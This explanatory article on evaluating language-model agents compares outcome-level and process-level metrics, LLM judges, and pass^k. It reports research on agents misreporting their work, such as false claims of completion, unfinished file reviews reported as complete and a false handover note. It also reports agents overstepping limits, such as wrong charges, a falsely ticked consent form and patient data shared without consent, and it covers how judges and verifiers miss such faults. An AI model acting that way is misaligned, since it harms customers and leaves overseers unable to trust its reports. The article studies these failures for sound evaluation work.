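# When process-level metrics are needed to evaluate language model systems

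## What can be graded in a language model system?

A language model takes a text prompt and produces a text response. To evaluate a model, a tester runs it on a set of prompts and has a grader score each response. The grader may be a person, a second language model, or a few lines of code that compare the response with an answer key. When the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the grader needs only the response, as was true of most tests of earlier language models.

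Many systems are now agents, which are language models run in a loop to call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The software that runs the loop is called the harness or scaffold. It sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a database query or a payment function. The model returns either a message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the record so far and sends the record back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a final message or reaches its step limit. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the cycle as observation, thought, action and new observation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also centres its description of agent evaluations on this "multi-turn feedback loop". In these evaluations, a model gets tools and a hard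 problem, such as debugging software.

A score for an agent is therefore a score for the model and the harness together, and a mistake in an early step can carry through all the later ones. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excluded agents from its guidance on automated testing because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox set-up.

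The loop also produces more than a response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, defines two terms that many evaluators now use. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The UK AI Security Institute gives much the same list in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The outcome is the final state of the environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Because "outcome" in ordinary English could mean either the agent's statement or the reservation, "end state" is a clearer name for the reservation.

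### One refund, four runs

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has four tools: one finds the order, one checks whether it qualifies for a refund, one pays the refund and one sends a confirmation email. Company policy requires the eligibility check before any payment. This order qualifies, so the correct end state is a single $60 refund in the payments table and an email in the outbox.

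Suppose a system attempts a task four times, and each attempt (a "run") ends with the same message to the customer: "I have refunded $60 to your card."

| Run | Final response | End state | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the proper run | "refunded $60" | refund and email present | four calls: find, check, pay, confirm |
| B, no eligibility check | "refunded $60" | refund and email present | three calls: find, pay, confirm |
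| C, no refund | "refunded $60" | email present, refund missing | four calls, but the payment tool returned an error |
| D, wasted calls | "refunded $60" | refund and email present | forty calls, 36 of them useless |

A grader that reads only the final response cannot tell any of these runs apart. A query to the payments table distinguishes run C from the others, but A, B and D still look the same. Runs B and D differ from the proper run only in their trajectories. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) similarly notes that when agents that answer questions with tools are judged only by final-answer accuracy, two agents with quite different trajectories count as equally good.

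Run B did this customer no harm, but an agent with the same habit will also pay the next customer's claim for a kettle that is two years old and out of policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this gap in the scoring of *τ-bench*, their set of simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks. An agent earns a 1 if the final database matches the one correct database and its messages to the user contain the required information, and a 0 otherwise. The paper notes that an agent could earn a 1 even if it issued a return without the user's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy.

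Run D wastes money and time. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, measures this kind of waste by dividing the length of the shortest successful trajectory by the length of the actual one. If the proper run, at four calls, is the shortest successful one, run D scores 4/40, or 0.1. The reference run needs to be chosen carefully, because if the end state alone defined success, the shortest successful run would be run B, at three calls, and the proper run's score would drop to 0.75 because it did the check.

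Run C is the one run where the end state is better evidence than the trajectory. A careful reader would find the error in run C's trajectory. But a trajectory records what the tools returned, and a payment tool can return "OK" without moving the money. The trajectory would then look exactly like run A's, and only the payments table would show the difference. So the end state is worth checking even when the full record of a run is available.

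Some agents write a plan before they act, and an evaluator can also grade the plan before any money moves. In run B, the plan might have omitted the eligibility check, or the agent might have skipped the check even though the plan listed it. The developer would fix these two faults in different places.

The other thing an evaluator can grade is a single component. Suppose the shop keeps its refund policy in a few hundred help-centre articles that the agent has to search. The search component, called the retriever, may return last year's policy, and a model that follows it faithfully will still treat the customer wrongly. An evaluator can test the retriever separately by giving it queries and checking which articles it returns. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company systems, puts component tests and agent tests in separate layers. Component tests check whether a component produced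 the right output, and agent tests check whether the agent "took the right path".

A system can also be little more than a retriever and a model, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where an assistant answers questions from a collection of documents. Indexing software first splits the documents into passages and stores them in searchable form. When a question arrives, the retriever picks the passages that match it best, and the model writes an answer from them. Either the retriever or the model can cause a bad answer, which is why Roitman lists separate metrics for retrieval and generation.

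### Outcome-level and process-level metrics

Metrics fall into two families, depending on what the grader sees. An outcome-level metric scores only the final response or the end state. A process-level metric uses something between the request and the result, such as the plan, the tool calls or the retrieved documents. *DynSTEER* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks that inspect only the finished code patch or the database records from trajectory evaluation, which examines planning decisions, tool calls and recoveries from errors.

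Whether a score is outcome-level or process-level depends on what is graded, regardless of the scoring method. A language model that rates the politeness of the refund message produces an outcome-level score. If the same model is given the whole trajectory and asked whether the agent checked eligibility before paying, it produces a process-level score. A count of tool calls is also process-level, even though nobody has to read the calls to get it.

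How much an outcome-level metric can detect depends partly on how much the environment records, and a test designer who controls the environment can make it record more. El Filali and Bedar recommend checking the log of a mock mail server rather than asking the model whether it sent the email. The log is part of the environment's end state, but it also records something the agent did along the way. Similarly, if the shop's software wrote a row to an audit table each time the eligibility tool ran, a check of the final database would catch run B.

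### Code, language models and people as graders

Code-based graders, one of three kinds that Anthropic describes, are fast, cheap and reproducible. They can query a table, run a test suite or search a trajectory for a named tool call. They are also brittle. For example, a grader that searches for "$60" rejects a reply that contains "sixty dollars" instead.

An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, handles that kind of variation and free text generally. In the usual setups, which Roitman describes, the judge gets the task and a rubric, then scores one response on a scale, picks the better of two, or compares a response with a reference answer. An LLM judge costs more than code and may give the same input different grades. Before anyone relies on it, it needs to be calibrated against human graders, especially experts in the subject, who are too slow and expensive to grade every run.

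Each kind of grader can work on either level, and one test often mixes them. Anthropic's guide sketches such a test for a support agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer:

- An LLM judge applies a rubric: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stayed with the policy it had fetched.
- Code checks the end state, where the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed.
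- Code looks in the trajectory for three required calls, which verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation.
- Code also enforces a limit of ten turns.

Anthropic offers this to show which graders are available, not to prescribe them. Elsewhere in the guide, it advises that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

The same four checks distinguish the kettle runs when the list of required calls includes the eligibility check. Run A passes all four. Run B fails the required-calls check. Run C passes that check because the agent called the payment tool, but it fails the end-state check. Run D exceeds the turn limit because it makes only one call per turn. We assume the rubric grader passes all four runs, since it sees only the polite closing message.

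How the evaluator combines the checks matters as much as the checks themselves. Anthropic allows evaluators to require every grader to pass, to set a threshold for a weighted total, or to use a hybrid of the two. If every grader must pass, only run A succeeds. If the four checks have equal weight and the threshold is three out of four, all the runs succeed, including the one in which the customer got no money. The final score can therefore hide process-level evidence that the test collected.

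### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

A language model's output varies from run to run, so one success on a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report one of two metrics with confusingly similar names.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a developer can sample several programs, run the unit tests on each and keep one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where a system can't process a customer's refund several times and keep the best result.

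If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task and the runs are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its pass@3 is one minus the chance of three failures, 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The two are equal at k = 1. At k = 10, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is about 6%.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate and has to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates for one task, where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a:

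pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. El Filali and Bedar give the simpler formula (c/n)^k, which yields 42% from the same data and, on average, overestimates pass^k when there are few runs.

Benchmarks then average pass^k over tasks, which gives a different result from averaging the success rates first and raising that mean to the power k. An agent that always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another has a mean success rate of 75%. Its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%, whereas cubing the mean would give about 42%. Two agents with the same mean success rate can therefore differ considerably in pass^k, depending on whether their failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over all of them.

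Both numbers are outcome-level metrics computed over repeated runs. They measure how consistently an agent reaches the required result, but not how it gets there. An agent that always behaves as in run B, on orders that happen to qualify, has a pass^k of 100% for any k. So does an agent that reaches the result every time but needs forty calls to do it.

The consistency of a system's path can be measured separately, but this requires process-level data. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work with web browsing and files. They scored the consistency of results, trajectories and resource use separately. For trajectories, they compared how often each type of action occurred in runs of the same task, and in what order the actions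 came. The agents were substantially more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

That variation can matter for a refund, since an agent that checks eligibility after paying makes the same calls as one that checks before. A perfect score on both comparisons would not show whether the agent checks eligibility at all, because an agent that skips the check in every run is also perfectly consistent.

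## Which failures can a check of the result not see?

A grader that receives only part of a run cannot distinguish two runs that are identical in that part, as the four kettle runs illustrate. A stronger grader model or a better prompt does not help, because the grader still does not receive the rest of the run.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, states this formally. Take a run r that contains a fault and its "clean parent" r₀, the same run without the fault. Write V(r) for the grader's view, meaning the part of the run that it receives, and say that the grader "flags" a run when it reports a fault. If the verdict depends only on the view, then:

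if V(r) = V(r₀), then P(grader flags r) = P(grader flags r₀)

The expected difference between the two flag rates is therefore zero. An LLM judge's verdicts on a single pair can still differ by chance, but these differences average out over many pairs. The argument does not cover a grader that queries the database itself, because each query adds to its view. If the two views differ, the grader has a chance to notice the fault but may still miss it.

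Three views matter most in practice: the reply (together with the user's request), the end state and the trajectory.

### Six faults in a simulated support desk

Mohammadi tested the argument on a simulated support desk much like the kettle shop. Its written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the customer does not qualify, and then reply. As in many real payment systems, the refund tool works even if the agent skipped the eligibility check.

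A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A second program took runs by the same script, introduced one fault into each and replayed the tool calls, so the tool results in the faulty runs are real outputs of the simulation. This gave 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types, or 400 runs in total including the clean ones.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Does the refund or escalation change? |
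|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | no |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | no |
| Pays the full price without the eligibility check | no | only if a restocking fee was due |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | yes |
| Stops before acting | yes | yes |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | no |

A check of the end state would catch 125 of the 300 faults, including 75 that don't show in the reply. The 50 invented promises appear in the reply but not in the refund records. The other 125 faults change neither the reply nor the records, so finding them requires reading the trajectory.

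The first LLM judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model that runs on a workstation. It received only the request and the reply, and was told in its prompt that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged their clean parents exactly as often. In the 151 pairs in which it graded both runs, its two verdicts were always the same. The usual measure, recall (the share of faults that a judge flags), would make this judge look like a mediocre but useful detector, because recall doesn't count flags on clean runs.

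The recall figures reflect how often the judge flags ordinary replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 clean escalations of orders already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs. Recall was 74% and 76% for the two fault types that occur only where a refund is due, and 34% for each of the two that occur in every scenario. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompts on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and the judge still could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

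### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination corrects for false alarms by taking the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracting the share of their clean parents that it flags.

The reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with invented promises, a recall of 50%. It also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is 25/50 − 17/50 = 0.16. This is the part of the recall that the promises themselves account for. A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a paired discrimination of zero. Llama 3.1 8B, another judge in the experiment, came close to this. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of −0.01.

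An overall false-alarm rate can't replace pairing. The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs with a wrong refund amount and 33% of all clean runs, but the 43-point difference can't be attributed to the wrong amounts alone. All the wrong-amount faults occur in cases with a restocking fee, which this judge often flags whether or not anything is wrong.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, use a similar control for a different task: checking whether an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They pair each outdated citation with the same citation in answer to a question about an earlier date, when the document was still in force. In their pilot, these pairs showed that a 32B open model with a seemingly excellent catch rate flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the date in the question.

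### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The same 14B model did far better when it received the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. This setup changed both what the model saw and what it was told to do, so Mohammadi later ran all four combinations of view and instruction. The table gives the paired discrimination on those 200 faults.

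| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the judge to check the steps helped only when it could see them, and then only for two types of fault. The judge that saw everything but was told to assess the reply caught all the missing eligibility checks and wrong amounts, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of 50 redundant lookups.

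Even the step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those nine were the same sentence about a 10-euro voucher. The judge caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a linked subscription, although nothing in the record mentions a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It had access to all the evidence, so missing information did not cause the error.

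A plain-code checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but it missed every redundant lookup and every invented promise.

The zero for the reply-only judge follows from the argument and should hold for any model that sees only the reply. The other numbers depend on one simulated environment, two small local models and faults that a program inserted one at a time. Real failures may be harder to spot. When Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, the rule checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

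### The trajectory does not contain the end state

It's tempting to conclude that a grader should simply read the whole trajectory. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this by comparing two judges that used the same model and the same definitions of harm. One read the trajectory. The other saw no trajectory but could query the environment after the agent had finished. The runs covered file systems, browsers and desktop software, and included 127 real harms on which both judges gave a verdict:

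| | Trajectory judge caught it | Trajectory judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge caught it | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

In one case that only the state judge caught, the agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded that the agent wrote a card, but not that the card replaced another. In eight of the ten cases that only the trajectory judge caught, the harm was that the agent complied with a bad instruction, and the environment was unchanged.

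Which view works better depends on the environment. In the browser tasks, the state judge caught 95% of harms and the trajectory judge caught 23%. In the desktop tasks, the state judge caught slightly fewer, 64% against 67%, and raised more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless runs against 6. A single judge with access to both sources missed more harms than the state judge. On the desktop tasks it made about half as many queries, which suggests that having the trajectory led it to check less. Setia and colleagues recommend running two separate judges and flagging a run if either does, which would have caught 86% of the harms.

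A grader may also receive less of the trajectory than its designer assumes. Harnesses often summarise old steps, bundle several calls into one or hand work to a second agent whose steps stay out of the main record. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took runs that a judge had assessed correctly and hid some of the steps in these ways. Bundling and delegation each eliminated about 31% of the correct verdicts, and removing the earlier history eliminated about 20%. In these cases the judge gave either a wrong verdict or no usable one. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. V in the visibility argument must therefore stand for what reaches the grader, not what the harness stored.

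### How far a better end-state check can go

Often the end state contains evidence of the failure, but the check doesn't cover it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for such gaps in two agent benchmarks by making small edits to correct runs. AppWorld simulates everyday apps and grades agents with tests on the apps' databases. In one task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a shared dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so that one coworker received two, and the run still passed because the tests matched each request to a coworker but didn't count the requests.

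In six of 48 AppWorld tasks, all built from two task templates, a harmful duplicate passed the result check. Adding one line per template to count the new records fixed this without a process-level metric: the check then rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software, had a similar gap. When its form check ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs in which Abrich had filled in an unrequested field.

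These counts don't show how often real agents make such changes, since Abrich designed the edits after reading the checks' source code. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited real agents for unrequested changes, because its checks confirm only that the requested state exists. The audit covered tasks that ask for information, where any change to the data is unrequested, and found changes in 9 of 465 tasks for one agent and 2 of 466 for another. Such changes were rare, but the tasks were short and each used a single platform.

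The kettle shop's check should therefore require exactly one new refund and no other changes, instead of checking whether a $60 refund exists. This would catch a double payment, but catching run B would still need an audit table.

### False success

Run C is a false success, meaning that the agent reports completion although the end state is wrong. A check of the end state catches this failure, so run C is almost the reverse of run B.

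Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common this is. The first data set was 9,876 public runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The end state was wrong in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion ("successfully") or admit failure ("I cannot"), and counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

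False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state. Advani suggests this independent check may discourage false claims, but only one domain has it, so other differences could explain the gap. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

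The second data set came from AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had marked 75.8% as "success". The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

Advani then asked whether a grader could detect false successes without checking the end state. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run from the comparison group. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On τ²-bench, where the comparison group was real successes, five LLM judges with several prompts never exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence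 that the work was done. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached 0.83. If staff could review only 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but the comparison group was runs in which the agent admitted failure. Telling those apart from false successes is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a reported success.

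Half of the classifier's flags at that 10% rate were false alarms, and its AUROC dropped to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or vice versa. Advani recommends using it to decide which runs to review first, and checking the environment directly where the stakes are high.

Newer models may make better judges. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra compared coding agents' reports with the preceding trajectory and reached 93% on macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. This setting is easier in one respect, because the human labels came from the same records that the model read.

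More recent agents still make false claims, at rates that depend heavily on the task and the setup:

- In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion.
- In *CodeActionBench* (2026), also about robots, the rates for three agents were 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts.
- *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed command-line tasks by an agent based on Kimi K3. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and every one of those reports said that all requirements had been verified.

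In all of these tests, a check that did not rely on the agent's own claim exposed the failure. So a tester with a good check of the end state does not need process-level metrics to catch false success.

Some false claims, though, are about the work itself, and checking the end state may not reveal them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, and 80.4% of those runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The tool calls show which files the agent opened, but the finished report does not. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

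A check of the final state can also miss a false claim if the agent later finishes the job. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected the delivery of some audio clips. One agent admitted the problem, and the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery, and both received full reward from a check of the final state.

### Five candidate conditions for process-level metrics

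A check of the end state may not be enough in five situations. Four come from the visibility argument and the fifth from simple statistics. They are only candidates, because a better check of the end state might be enough in each one.

1. The task has rules about the path, as in run B. Runs that reach the required end state but break a rule on the way are called corrupt successes, the subject of *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model. An instruction to read every file is also a rule of this kind.

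2. The agent can affect things that the check does not cover. A tester can count records and compare whole databases, but cannot list every possible side effect in advance. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore search the trajectory separately for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

3. A shortcut can produce the right result. If the environment contains an answer key, a copied answer looks the same as one that the agent worked out. The score then says little about how the agent will perform when there is no key to copy.

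4. The developer needs to know why runs fail. An agent that picks the wrong product and an agent that meets a login page without having a password both score zero on the result. Rosset and colleagues give each run a process score as well as an outcome score, and they do not deduct process points for obstacles outside the agent's control.

5. The task is long and most runs fail. Here the problem is too few successes to compare. Suppose one agent succeeds in 1% of its runs and another in 2%. In 50 runs each, the first has a 61% chance of no successes at all (0.99⁵⁰) and the second a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). About 22% of the time both will score zero, although one is twice as good as the other. Counting completed subgoals might separate them sooner, and sometimes the end state is enough for this, for example when the task is to convert a hundred files and the tester can count how many the agent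 converted correctly.

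## How often do successful agents break the rules?

Rules about the path, the first of the five candidate conditions, matter for evaluation only if agents often break them and still reach the right end state. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, whose score reflects some rule violations but not others.

### Which broken rules change τ-bench's score?

In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent serving them has database tools and a written policy to follow. The 115 retail tasks involve cancelling, changing, returning and exchanging orders, and the 50 airline tasks involve booking, changing and cancelling flights. Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one final database state for each task. A run scores 1 if the database ends in that state and the agent's messages contain the required information, which code checks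 by searching for exact strings. For example, when a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much two options would save, the messages must include "54.04" and "41.64".

Agents lose their reward for many violations. Some tools reject a forbidden request outright, such as a payment with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Others carry out requests that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline tool that checks only whether a reservation exists before cancelling it. But a forbidden cancellation changes the database, so the run scores 0.

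An agent that breaks a rule can still score 1 only if the database ends up as it should. For example, the agent can skip the customer's confirmation. It can also misinform the customer, because the scoring checks the messages only for required strings.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas, in *Beyond Task Completion*, developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to grade what this score leaves out. They divide an agent's actions into reads, which fetch information, writes, which change data, and communications, which are messages to the customer. Four integrity checks then compare these actions with the policy, with the tool results and with each other. In the kettle shop, they would work like this:

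- Policy compliance compares what the agent did with the rules. Run B fails because the agent paid without checking eligibility.
- Policy faithfulness compares what the agent said about the rules with the rules themselves. An agent fails if it promises refunds for three years when the shop allows one.
- Execution consistency compares what the agent said it did with its tool calls. An agent fails if it reports sending an email but never called the email tool.
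- Data faithfulness compares the facts in the agent's messages with what the tools returned. An agent fails if it quotes $80 for a kettle that the order record lists at $60.

Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's direct questions. GPT-5 acted as the LLM judge for all six. It read the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript, and marked each check 0 or 1. The gated score multiplies everything together:

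gated success = success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × respect for wishes × questions answered

A single zero turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task:

| | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
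| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success but lower on gated success. No model, including GPT-5, completed more than 24% of the retail tasks cleanly in all four attempts (gated pass^4).

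The models also failed in different ways. This table divides up the errors in each model's corrupt airline successes:

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Policy faithfulness | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Execution consistency | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Data faithfulness | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Wishes and questions | 11% | 2% | 6% |

GPT-5 offered compensation that the policy did not allow, and it sometimes agreed to an action without making the tool call. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated rules, and once made up a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral-Large-3 got facts and sums wrong. For example, it quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. A developer could use a model's pattern of errors to decide what to fix, which would not be possible from the success rate alone.

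### How far to trust the 27% to 78%

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so it may have been lenient with its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 60 of 63 for Mistral-Large-3, a precision of about 94% to 95%. They report no similar review of the runs that the judge passed, and any violations it missed would make the true rates higher than the reported ones.

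Multiplying six checks also gives the judge six chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly failed 3% of clean runs, and these errors were independent, a model that never broke a rule would appear to have 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, corrupt successes. The problem looks smaller in the airline tasks, where the review found 7 false flags against roughly 170 clean successes, a combined false-alarm rate of about 4%. But the change in ranking comes from the retail successes, which had no full review.

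Some of the confirmed errors were not the agent's fault. The simulated customer sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to act. Cao and colleagues attribute four of Mistral-Large-3's 14 execution failures to this.

The definition of a violation probably matters more than the judge's mistakes, because the gate gives a false statement about baggage the same weight as a forbidden payment. Of the 178 errors in the corrupt airline successes, 95 were misstatements of policy or data, and only 50 were failures of policy compliance. Some of those 50 were offers that the agent never carried out.

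When code checks the rules instead, the rates are much lower. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) applied coded rules to three sets of successful runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and found violations in 1 of 152, 10 of 189 and 17 of 98 (17%). These rules cover tool calls but not what the agent tells the customer. Yu also used smaller models than Cao and colleagues did, so the gap doesn't come from the rules alone.

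Coded rules still require someone to interpret the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent's data-changing calls broke the airline policy, in both failed and successful runs. If the customer must confirm every change separately, 66.3% of the calls were violations. If one "yes" can cover a batch of changes, the rate drops to 36.8%. The agent was more consistent across repeated runs when software blocked forbidden calls, which is consistent with many forbidden changes already failing τ-bench's result check.

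### Harmful violations and harmless ones

Some corrupt successes would clearly have hurt someone. In one run, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but Mistral-Large-3 charged $209. The final database was correct because the upgrade did cost $209. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but still told a human colleague in its handover note that the customer was a Gold member. The colleague might have paid compensation because of the note, but the database had not changed, so the run earned full reward.

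A run by Kimi-K2-Thinking contains both a harmful violation and a mostly harmless one. The agent told a customer that a connecting flight left at 5 pm, when the tool result showed 11 pm. Later, the booking system did not allow a refund to the travel certificate that the customer had chosen, and the agent put the refund on a gift card without asking, which broke the confirmation rule. But the gift card was the original payment method, and the task describes a customer who is content with a refund to it.

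Cao and colleagues did not count harmful and harmless violations separately, though they suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. Their figures therefore estimate how often successful agents depart from the procedure, and the share that leaves a customer worse off must be smaller. Harmless violations can still be worth counting because the same behavior may do harm in another case, as with run B.

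### Newer models, other domains

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) is the closest replication on recent models, and its grades do not depend on an LLM judge. The agents help patients get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. The 47 simulated cases are based on real cases that expert patient advocates reviewed. Before each action takes effect, code checks whether the agent has the necessary permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action.

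Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, and 254 of those 921 (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission, in 126 it acted or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited; some runs did more than one of these. Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the most common was sharing patient information without it.

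In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact a primary care office. The agent ticked a box on the consent form stating that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, although it had never discussed this with him. It then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case included the false statement on the form.

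Agents did not break rules to save effort. When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation took six more steps on average. Many agents had also read the relevant instructions. Permission failures occurred in 29% of runs where the agent had opened the guide to consent and 39% of runs where it had not.

Errors are still possible without an LLM judge. A language model translates the agents' requests into operations that the code can check, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure how accurately it did so on these runs. A mistranslated request could count as a violation.

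Most of the tasks in two studies can be completed without breaking a rule. Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed with software that every one of their cases has a safe route. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports up to 32 attempts by eight models at each of 644 tasks. The models completed 590 of the tasks at least once, and in 555 of these at least one successful attempt stayed within the agent's authority. In the other 35, every successful attempt overstepped it.

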